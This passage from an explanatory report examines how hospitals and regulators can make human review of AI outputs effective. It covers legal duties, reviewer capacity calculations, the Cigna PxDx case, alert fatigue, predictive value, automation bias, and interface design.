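This reasoning is sound, but the guidance applies it to the urgency of the task, not the clinician's workload. Drafting software could qualify as non-urgent even if a clinician has 300 routine drafts to check and less time for each than a colleague has for one urgent alert.

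### Federal agencies and certified health records

American federal agencies have their own oversight duties as buyers of AI. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for the government, issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on the use of AI and M-25-22 on its purchase. They bind federal agencies, including the Department of Veterans Affairs and its hospitals, but not private hospitals.

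M-25-21 sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The agency must test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. Agencies had a year to comply, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing. M-25-22 directs agencies to write contracts that let them meet these requirements. Neither memorandum sets a minimum review time or a share of errors that reviewers must catch.

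In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing contracts for the government, published a draft AI clause for those contracts. It dealt largely with control of government data and the terms on which agencies may use a system. An agency should check which version of the clause, if any, its contract contains, and shouldn't assume the clause covers reviewers' working conditions.

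Arthur Sidney, a lawyer and former congressional chief of staff, argues that an agency can comply with a rule on human review by appointing someone who has too little time, knowledge or backing to challenge the system. Sidney's FedScoop opinion article, *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, offers no data, but the Polish job centres show that this can happen.

Private hospitals benefit more from a federal rule on certified health record software. Since January 2025, developers of this software have had to give users information about the predictive models they supply. The 31 required items include how the developer tested the model and whether it should inform, augment or replace clinical management. The software must also let hospitals export users' feedback on older, rule-based decision support, including the action each user took. The rule doesn't require this for predictive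 models, though it would be just as useful there.

In December 2025 the health department proposed removing the requirement to disclose information about AI models, so a hospital that wants this information should ask for it in the tender. It should also ask for a data export showing what users did with each AI output, which it will need later to find out how they review it.

### Safety cases in England

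England has two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for the manufacturer and DCB0160 for the organisation that deploys it. NHS England treats both as mandatory. Each standard requires the organisation it covers to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. The organisation must also keep a hazard log, which lists the ways the software could harm patients and what reduces each risk, and write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. DCB0160 requires a hospital to consider how its own staff will use the software, so it can't simply reuse the manufacturer's safety case.

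The hazard log typically lists human review as a control, meaning something that lowers a risk. In the hypothetical hospital, the hazard might be "wrong output enters the patient's record" and the control "clinician checks each output". The safety officer may then lower the risk rating, but the lower rating is a guess unless someone knows how many of the 30 daily errors reviewers catch. Neither standard sets a catch rate for people who review AI output, though the hospital can record one in the log, next to the name of the person responsible for it.

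DCB0160 still applies after go-live, when the hospital must keep collecting and reviewing safety concerns. The low monitoring scores in Adesuyi and colleagues' study suggest that a hospital with this duty may not be ready to carry it out.

The table compares what each rule demands and who would notice if review stopped working.

| Rule | Who bears the duty | Duty | Evidence required | Checks after deployment |
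|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from 2027 or 2028) | Vendor | Build a system that people can understand, override and stop | Technical documents and a conformity assessment | The vendor monitors; national authorities can investigate |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (from 2027 or 2028) | Buyer | Assign competent, trained people with authority and support; follow the instructions | Logs, but no set measure of review quality | The buyer monitors; national authorities can investigate |
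| FDA's fourth criterion | Vendor that wants to avoid device regulation | Let clinicians review the basis for advice | Information in the software or its labelling | None under device rules if the software is exempt |
| OMB memoranda | Federal agency | Test, monitor and oversee high-impact AI | Test results and an impact assessment | The agency monitors itself |
| US rule on certified health records | Developer of the record software | Disclose how predictive models work and what they are for | The required items of information | Certification bodies can check the software, not how clinicians review its advice |
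| DCB0129 | Manufacturer | Identify and reduce risks to patients | Hazard log and safety case | The manufacturer reviews reported safety problems |
| DCB0160 | Deploying organisation | Do the same for local use | Its own hazard log and safety case | The organisation monitors itself |

### Why regulators leave the details open

Regulators have reasons for not specifying more. Article 14 ties oversight measures to the system's risks, autonomy and context, which vary widely. A rule requiring two minutes of review per output would allow far too little time for a summary of a long case file and more than needed for one extracted dose. The FDA likewise lets vendors choose another approach if it enables independent review. When the European Union weakened the literacy duty, it said that strict obligations didn't suit every kind of organisation and added to the burden, especially for smaller ones.

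The EDPS warns that if lawmakers rely on simplistic assumptions about how oversight works, the resulting duties may be unclear or too weak to protect anyone. It rejects the assumption that a decision isn't automated as long as a person makes it. For example, Durham police in England used a tool called HART to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool's recommendation. The EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on such recommendations to treat the system as if it were operating autonomously, and to design the oversight accordingly. Some critics argue that weak oversight rules can also make a flawed system look legitimate.

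The argument about context justifies letting each hospital choose its own review time, but not leaving reviews unmeasured. A law could still require hospitals to record how long reviews take and how many known errors reviewers catch. None of the rules in the table clearly requires both.

The Commission could add these measurements to the guidelines that the amended Act requires it to issue on applying Articles 14 and 26. But the Omnibus requires it to pay particular attention to the needs of smaller companies and local public authorities, so it may hesitate. For now, a buyer who wants these figures has to obtain them by agreement, perhaps starting from voluntary model clauses.

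## Calculating whether reviewers will have enough time and attention

Whoever sets the rule that a person must check every output, the buyer has to supply the time for checking. A buyer can work out before signing whether that time exists:

outputs per day × minutes per proper review ≤ number of reviewers × minutes each spends reviewing

Suppose a proper review, which compares the output with the evidence behind it, takes three minutes at the hypothetical hospital. Reviewing all 600 daily outputs would then take 1,800 minutes, or 30 hours, but two reviewers working seven hours each have only 14 hours. They could review 280 outputs properly and leave 320 unchecked. If errors fall evenly across the queue, 16 of the day's 30 wrong outputs would be among those 320. Or they could spread their time evenly and give each output 84 seconds, less than half the time it needs.

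The three minutes must be an average that includes the hard cases. Suppose 80% of outputs take one minute to check and the other 20% take eleven. The average is three minutes, but a manager who times a typical output will get one minute and wrongly conclude that the queue needs only ten hours, leaving two reviewers with four hours to spare.

The plan also has to survive ordinary bad days.

| Situation | Outputs | Reviewer hours | Seconds per output | Proper reviews possible |
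|---|---|---|---|---|
| The day as planned | 600 | 14 | 84 | 280 (47%) |
| Each reviewer loses an hour to meetings and interruptions | 600 | 12 | 72 | 240 (40%) |
| Volume grows by 20% | 720 | 14 | 70 | 280 (39%) |
| One reviewer is ill | 600 | 7 | 42 | 140 (23%) |
| Volume has grown and one reviewer is ill | 720 | 7 | 35 | 140 (19%) |

Growth in the tool's use is easy to overlook because it looks like success. When another ward starts using it, the number of outputs rises, but nobody has to approve a change to the reviewers' rota.

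Five reviewers would supply 35 hours, which is enough for the planned day. If one is ill, the other four supply 28 and the hospital is two hours short, so it needs a sixth for cover. The time spent on review also changes the business case. If staff used to spend four minutes producing each output by hand, the work took 40 hours a day. Proper review takes 30 hours, so the tool saves ten hours a day, not 40.

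Daily totals also don't show peaks. Suppose 240 outputs arrive between 9 and 11 a.m. Five reviewers can check 200 in those two hours, which leaves 40 waiting. That's harmless if nobody needs them until the afternoon. If the wards need them at 11, either the wards wait or the outputs go out unchecked. The buyer should ask the vendor for hourly volumes from a similar hospital and decide how long each kind of output can wait.

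If the promised reviews require more time and attention than the reviewers have, the hospital can hire more reviewers, pay for a better display that shortens each check, or promise to review fewer outputs. Leaving the reviewers to absorb the shortfall is also a decision, though probably an undocumented one.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

The American health insurer Cigna has spent several years defending a claim review process that uses PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), software that compares the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If the two don't match, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by the company to review claims. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds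 up to about 100 hours of work, compared with 15,000 hours if each claim had taken three minutes.

The reporters relied on internal records and former employees. One former Cigna doctor told them, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Medical directors received monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said reviewing every rejection manually would have meant hiring many more medical directors. An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims. On this account, the savings depended on doctors not opening the files.

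Checking that two codes don't match takes very little time, but a reviewer may have to read the patient's file to judge whether a test was necessary. ProPublica reports that Cigna refused to cover a man's $350 vitamin D test, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found that the test had been necessary. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, so it could have learned little from appeals about how many denials were wrong.

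Cigna (2023) replied that the media had misrepresented a simple process for paying doctors faster. According to its list of facts about PxDx, the process covers about 50 low-cost procedures, takes place after treatment, uses no algorithms or AI, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it handles. Cigna says medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, but the list doesn't include the company's own figure for how long a review takes. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied the 1.2-second allegation and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. Whether the software counts as AI doesn't matter for a capacity calculation, because a doctor needs as long to read a file after a simple code match as after a neural network's recommendation.

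Patients filed that lawsuit in July 2023. In March 2025, the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of it continue. The patients' insurance plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary. The judge rejected an interpretation that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and wrote that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly couldn't even oversee the algorithm.

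At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish how long the reviews took. As Courthouse News explains, the judge wasn't deciding the merits. The order also narrowed the case by finding that three of the six plaintiffs couldn't challenge PxDx. Cigna gave evidence that it hadn't used the process on their claims, and they offered no evidence that it had.

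The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August 2026 dismissed one named plaintiff, leaving two. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed twelve days later, the parties report that Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They propose to file their arguments between October 2026 and March 2027 on whether the case can proceed as a class action. The trial date is 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

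The case is still open, but any organisation that promises a decision by a qualified person can already learn from it. The organisation's software probably records how long each review took, and a court may one day compare those times with the promise.

### What wears attention down

Reviewers with enough time can still stop paying attention. Most of the evidence on this is about alerts, so it applies directly to people who respond to AI warnings and only by analogy to people who check AI drafts.

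Researchers have explained alert fatigue in two ways, which call for different remedies. One explanation is cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive more information than they have the time or mental capacity to sort, and uninformative alerts add to it. If this is the cause, a hospital should remove those alerts or simplify the work. The other explanation is desensitisation, in which people respond less and less to an alert the longer they are exposed to it. In that case, the hospital should retire old alerts or change how they look.

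*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, they received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about drug allergies and interactions. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders, and clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

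If overload was to blame, clinicians should have accepted fewer alerts when they had more work, more complex work or more uninformative alerts. The team measured the amount of work by patients and visits per year, and its complexity mainly by the number of conditions patients had and the number of alerts per visit. There were over a million alerts, too many to read and judge individually, so the team estimated how many were uninformative by counting repeats, meaning alerts that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Repeats made up 26.2% of the median clinician's reminders and 31.8% of the drug alerts.

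Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats. In the researchers' model these effects multiply, so three more reminders per visit would reduce acceptance to about a third of its former level (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). A clinician who had accepted 20% of reminders would accept about 7%. The pattern for drug alerts was similar but statistically weaker, because acceptance was already near zero and could hardly fall.

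Repeating an alert also rarely changed a clinician's decision. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 87.9% of its repeats, and those who overrode a drug alert overrode 99.9% of its repeats. Repeats are therefore an obvious target for programmes that cut alerts.

The number of patients or visits per year made no difference to acceptance. This doesn't show that reviewers can handle any volume, because a clinician who works five days a week sees more patients than one who works two, without necessarily being more rushed on any given day. Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure or interruptions. They also warn that their measures were new and that an observational study of one record system may not apply elsewhere.

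To test for desensitisation, the team followed six newly introduced reminders and looked for an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline. Only a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65 showed this pattern, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australian hospitals for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Some said alerts had made them anxious early on, but the anxiety faded and they began clicking automatically. One called alerts "part of the furniture". Some became careful again after making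 a mistake, then slipped back into the habit.

These findings may be compatible. Ancker's team asked whether clinicians tired of each new reminder, whereas the Australian doctors described getting used to alerts in general. Clinicians who already see dozens of different reminders may give a new one little attention from the first day, so there would be no early peak to measure.

The interviews also suggest causes that a log of overrides can't show. Doctors mentioned time pressure, the type of shift, their mood, and alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's chart for another reason. Some had never learned how they were supposed to respond. *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care* (2025), a review of nine studies of general practitioners, likewise found that short consultations kept doctors from dealing with many of their reminders. Time and attention are hard to separate,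 since a rushed reader has more reason to take mental shortcuts.

### Frequent overrides and wrong overrides

Clinicians override most alerts, but the rate depends heavily on the hospital and the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a systematic review of 23 studies, found override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. The newest meta-analysis, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), covers only drug-interaction alerts. It reports a pooled override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, so the pooled rate is a poor forecast for any one hospital.

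None of these rates measures how many overrides were mistakes. To find out, someone has to compare a sample of overrides with the patients' records. HealthExec's *Study* summarises research in which Karen Nanji of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues did this. About two million medication orders set off 157,483 alerts. Clinicians overrode 82,889 of these alerts (53%), and the researchers judged about half of the overrides appropriate.

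The average combines types of alert that differ greatly. Clinicians overrode 77.4% of allergy alerts and 78.0% of alerts about dosing for patients with poor kidney function, so a dashboard of override rates would show almost no difference between them. But according to the 2020 review's breakdown of Nanji's results, 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with only 12% of the kidney overrides. Clinicians therefore wrongly dismissed about six of every 100 allergy alerts and about 69 of every 100 kidney alerts. A hospital that switched off both types because of their override rates would remove allergy alerts that were mostly unnecessary, but also kidney alerts that clinicians usually needed.

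The share of drug-interaction overrides that experts considered appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% across the studies in the review. Nanji's team put it at 12% in this study and 62% in another. Some of this variation must reflect real differences between hospitals and their alerts, but each research team also wrote its own criteria. In many studies, doctors could justify an override by saying they would monitor the patient, which doesn't prove that they did. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that only five of their 44 studies looked at clinical outcomes, so researchers know far more about what clinicians click than about what happens to patients afterwards.

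A buyer should therefore ask a vendor for override rates by type of alert and the results of any review of whether those overrides were right.

### Why an accurate tool can still be mostly wrong when it raises an alarm

One reason clinicians see so many useless alerts is mathematical, and applies to good software too. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, depends on three quantities. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly leaves alone. Prevalence is how common the condition is among the people the tool checks. Bayes' rule combines them:

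PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Imagine a tool with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, running on 10,000 patients.

| Prevalence | Patients with the condition | Correct alerts | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 800 | 69% |
| 5% | 500 | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 990 | 8% |
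| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 999 | 1% |

The tool's sensitivity and specificity are the same in every row. At a prevalence of 1%, however, eleven out of twelve alerts are false because healthy patients far outnumber those with the condition. A vendor that tested the tool on records in which half the patients had the condition could truthfully report a PPV of 90%, but a hospital where 1% of patients have it would get 8%. The buyer should ask for the sensitivity, the specificity and the prevalence in the test data, then redo the calculation with its own prevalence.

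Low PPVs occur in practice. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* examined 382 medication alerts and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the figure for all alerts may be higher. A doctor who dismissed every alert in that sample unread would have been right more than nine times in ten, which helps explain how doctors get into the habit of doing so.

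For a rare condition, improving specificity raises the PPV far more than improving sensitivity does. At a prevalence of 1%, raising the imaginary tool's sensitivity from 90% to 100% lifts the PPV only from 8.3% to 9.2%, while raising its specificity from 90% to 99% lifts the PPV to 48%. The usual way to raise an existing tool's specificity is to raise its alert threshold, but it then misses more real cases. How many misses to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms is a clinical decision, and the buyer shouldn't leave it to the vendor's default setting.

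PPV also affects the time calculation. At 1% prevalence the tool produces 1,080 alerts. If each takes three minutes to check, staff spend 54 hours finding 90 patients, or 36 minutes per patient. That may be well worth the time for a cancer but almost certainly isn't for a minor drug interaction.

A low PPV doesn't always make a tool useless. Suppose the hypothetical hospital's vendor adds a feature that flags suspicious outputs, again with 90% sensitivity and specificity. Each day it would flag 27 of the 30 wrong outputs and 57 of the 570 correct ones. Only 32% of the flags would be right, but the two reviewers could check all 84 in just over four hours and use the rest of their time on 196 unflagged outputs chosen at random. They would then properly review about 28 of the 30 wrong outputs. Without the feature, if they chose all 280 outputs at random, they would review about 14 of the wrong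 ones.

The hospital would have to test the feature on its own outputs before relying on it, because a model may assign high confidence to serious errors. The hospital would also have to stop telling patients and regulators that a clinician reviews every output.

### Making oversight a job that people can do well

Even if the hypothetical hospital has enough reviewers, they will spend most of their time checking correct outputs. One output in 20 is wrong, so they work for an hour, on average, for each error they could find. If the vendor improves the tool until only 1% of outputs are wrong, they work for five hours per error, which makes the checking duller and its cost harder to defend.

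Work design is the field of organisational psychology that studies how a job's content and organisation affect the people who do it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI review. The paper starts from the premise that effective oversight needs motivated reviewers, and a hospital can't meet the EDPS's condition about reviewers' intentions just by writing it into a job description.

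The researchers ran four workshops with people from psychology and computer science. They first gave participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student test answers, less than 15 seconds each, and told them that university regulations required a human check. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that used their judgment, such as working out where the AI tended to award points it shouldn't, or making sure that borderline answers got a fair grade. Some preferred to check answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Doing so may keep a reviewer motivated, but the errors could well be in other answers, so a hospital shouldn't let reviewers pick their cases on that basis alone.

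The participants wanted to understand their role clearly, see how the AI reached its results, contribute meaningfully to the work, and have contact with other reviewers and with the AI. Faas and colleagues connect these wishes to SMART, an existing model in which good work is stimulating, allows mastery, gives people autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands.

For the hypothetical hospital, this might mean that reviewers spend part of the day on other clinical work. They would learn which of their corrections were right, so they could improve. They could spend longer on a difficult output without falling behind a target. They would meet regularly to compare errors, and someone would pass recurring ones to the vendor. Cigna's scorecards reportedly measured how many cases each doctor cleared, which encourages reviewers to hurry rather than look closely.

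The evidence for such changes is still thin. The workshop participants spent only 20 minutes on the task before sketching their ideal interfaces on paper. The workshops show what people found frustrating and what they thought would help, but not whether improving the job helps reviewers catch more errors. Still, most of these changes cost little compared with hiring another reviewer.

The demand that work be tolerable is the exception, because it reduces the hours available. The first calculation assumed that a reviewer can compare outputs with records for seven hours a day. If the hospital decides it can reasonably ask for only five, two reviewers can properly check 200 outputs a day instead of 280. Checking all 600 then takes at least six reviewers instead of five, without allowing for sick leave.

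## Checking whether reviewers will notice wrong outputs

Six reviewers would have time to compare every output with the patient's record, but they could still miss many of the 30 wrong ones. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues on how well doctors catch errors in AI drafts. Twenty primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to edit and send. Four drafts contained errors. On average the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Even so, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

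The share of wrong outputs that reviewers notice and correct is their catch rate. A buyer can add it to the capacity calculation:

errors that get through = wrong outputs × (1 − share reviewed × catch rate)

With six reviewers who catch a third of the errors they review, the hypothetical hospital would let through 20 of its 30 daily errors. With two reviewers, who can properly review only 47% of the outputs, it would let through about 25 at the same catch rate. But if those two caught 80% of the errors they reached, about 19 would get through, slightly fewer than with six inattentive reviewers.

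The one-third figure may not apply to a particular hospital. The experiment was a simulation in which four drafts, or 22%, were faulty, compared with 5% of outputs at the hypothetical hospital. All the doctors worked from AI drafts, so the results don't show how many mistakes they would have made writing the replies themselves. Still, a buyer that doesn't know its own reviewers' catch rate has little reason to assume it is high.

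### Why people accept wrong outputs

One cause of automation bias is anchoring. People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it. A radiologist who opens an X-ray labelled "normal" starts from that label and needs a reason to abandon it.

People also search less when a machine has already given an answer. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites research by Skitka and colleagues that found this. It also describes a study where clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Some patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

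The absence of a warning can mislead people too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests readers treat an unmarked image as partly cleared.

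Trust also builds up as a tool keeps being right. In an experiment published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly:

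| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably overstate the problem in daily work. The researchers invented the suggestions, no patient depended on the readings, and real tools make far fewer errors. Because every reader saw the same ten correct suggestions first, the experiment can't show how much those ten contributed.

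But a similar run of correct outputs can easily occur in ordinary use. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a new reviewer has a 60% chance of starting with ten correct ones in a row (0.95^10). If the vendor reduces the error rate to 1%, the chance rises to 90%. Some clinicians may trust the AI without such a run. In the experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, nobody told participants whether the AI had passed any tests, and they probably assumed that it had.

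Reviewers can also be slow to notice that a tool has got worse. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment with 48 participants in which the AI became less reliable over time. Participants' trust in it fell slightly, but only six mentioned the decline unprompted. Even when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, only 37.5% reported noticing the decline. A hospital therefore can't count on its reviewers to report that an update has made the software less accurate.

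Wrong advice from people can also mislead reviewers. Sánchez cites an experiment that presented the same wrong advice to doctors as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy about equally. A second reviewer who can see the first one's decision may therefore add less protection than the hospital expects.

### Evidence that reviewers can catch errors

Other studies are more encouraging. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and turned 23 right answers into wrong ones. When a doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 64.6% of the time, which is far from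 blind acceptance but still means giving up a correct answer in about a third of those cases.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found that people agreed with wrong recommendations less often than with right ones. Experts and people with more confidence in their own judgment were harder to mislead.

In daily work, clinicians sometimes discard much of what the AI offers. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians in a Dutch-speaking setting, who sent 919 replies over 16 weeks. They started from a blank page for 42% of the replies, and kept more than a tenth of the AI's text in only about a quarter of them. These clinicians weren't simply approving the drafts, though they can't have saved much typing. Their edits don't prove that they would notice errors, because a clinician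 who rewrites a draft for its tone might still miss a wrong dose.

Review can also remove a large share of errors. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. It also reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft. At that pace, editing the hypothetical hospital's 600 daily outputs would take 45 hours.

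These results probably differ partly because the checks differed in difficulty. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to corroborate. Before trying to make reviewers more vigilant, a buyer should find out whether the vendor can make errors easier to find, for example by showing the prescription next to the dose extracted from it.

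### Whether the human or the AI goes first

The NHS sites asked readers to finish their own assessment before opening the AI result, so that they couldn't anchor on it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which asking people to decide first reduced over-reliance. But recent trials don't show that deciding first reliably improves the final decision.

The most direct comparison is *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), in which 70 American doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who answered before consulting it scored 82%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than ten points. Both groups beat the 75% that doctors scored with conventional resources.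 Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

This trial doesn't establish that the AI should go first. It measured the overall quality of diagnosis, and because the AI alone scored at least 87%, a doctor who simply deferred to it would usually have gained. But a buyer who relies on reviewers as a safeguard needs to know what they do when the AI is wrong.

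In the trial, doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI, which was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, quotes those instructions. In a sample of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. An AI that has seen the doctor's answer may agree with it for that reason, so the software should keep the two answers separate until both are final.

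Showing advice only on request doesn't solve the problem either. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants who asked for the AI's advice were more likely to follow it, right or wrong, than those who saw it automatically, presumably because they asked when they were unsure. Those who didn't ask avoided some of the AI's errors but also missed its correct advice, and overall performance was about the same.

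A trial at University Hospitals of Leicester may provide better evidence for X-rays. Staff will read the same X-rays with the AI result shown either before or after their own first look. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Timing in Chest X-ray Interpretation Using Eye-Tracking (CREAITED)* lists the trial as still enrolling. It plans to recruit only about 24 people, and its main outcome is reading time, so it may not establish which order helps staff catch more errors.

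When the judgment is short, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture, having readers answer before they see the AI's output also leaves a record of what they first thought. The hospital can then count how often they changed a right answer to a wrong one because of the AI. For a drafted letter, the reviewer would have to write the letter first, which defeats the purpose of the software. Before opening the draft, the reviewer could instead note the two or three facts the letter must contain. That would take less time and might help reviewers catch omissions, but the hospital would have to test it.

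### Making rejection as easy as acceptance

Some systems make disagreeing more work than agreeing. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which recommends the next case or action for immigration staff to consider. According to documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International and reported by the Guardian in November 2024, officials had to tick boxes and write an explanation to reject a recommendation about returning someone to another country. To accept it, they only had to click a button and confirm an update to other systems.

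The Home Office replied that a caseworker reviewed every recommendation on its merits. That may be true, but a tired official with a long queue had a good reason to accept the recommendation. The documents don't show how often officials accepted recommendations they should have rejected.

In Spain, police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of gender violence will be attacked again. Officers can overrule the score, but the New York Times reported in July 2024 that they accepted it about 95% of the time. Officials said there would be more violence without the system.

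A high acceptance rate is hard to interpret by itself. At the hypothetical hospital, perfect reviewers would accept the 570 correct outputs and reject the 30 wrong ones, for an acceptance rate of 95%. Reviewers who rejected 30 outputs at random would have the same rate but catch only one or two errors a day. To tell the two groups apart, someone has to check a sample of accepted outputs against the evidence.

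A buyer can reduce the imbalance by no longer requiring a written reason for rejecting an output, or by requiring one for accepting it too. Sánchez favours recording reasons for both, and argues that "the AI said so" shouldn't count as one. Reasons for accepting can show whether a reviewer checked the output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had changed their reading of a mammogram after seeing the AI's result. Some said the result had made them notice something they had overlooked, so they had clearly gone back to the image. Others said they trusted the AI more than themselves, which doesn't show whether they looked again.

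However, if each reason takes 30 seconds to write, giving one for every acceptance could take five hours a day for 600 outputs, and staff will soon be pasting in the same sentence. The hospital could ask for reasons on a random tenth of acceptances, which would take about half an hour a day. Or it could have reviewers click on the line in the patient's record that supports the output, so that they have to find the evidence before accepting. Both suggestions are inferences from how people respond to effort, so a buyer should try either one on its own reviewers before paying for it.

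Making an AI's output as easy to reject as to accept doesn't make the two choices equally risky for the reviewer. The radiographers in Stavropoulou and colleagues' study hesitated to dismiss the AI's flags because they would have to answer for a missed cancer, and a shorter form wouldn't have removed that risk.

### Explanations, sources and confidence scores

Vendors often offer explanations as a remedy for over-reliance, but the evidence that they work is mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the harm. *Trusting the Tool* cites research suggesting that explanations reduce over-reliance if checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A highlighted line in a blood test report may therefore be more useful than three fluent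 paragraphs of reasoning.

Links to sources seem likely to make an AI's answers easy to check. Chanda and colleagues asked doctors whether each source supported the AI's answer, then compared that judgment with what the doctors did.

| Situation | Doctor thought a source supported the AI | Doctor thought no source did |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor wrong at first: doctor switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
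| AI wrong, doctor right at first: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Doctors resisted wrong advice very well when its sources looked irrelevant, but badly when they looked relevant. The sources may not have caused all of this difference, since doctors who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. The bottom row also covers only 48 decisions. Still, a vendor can't treat links to sources as proof of safety. The buyer should check how often the cited passage supports the output for the particular patient.

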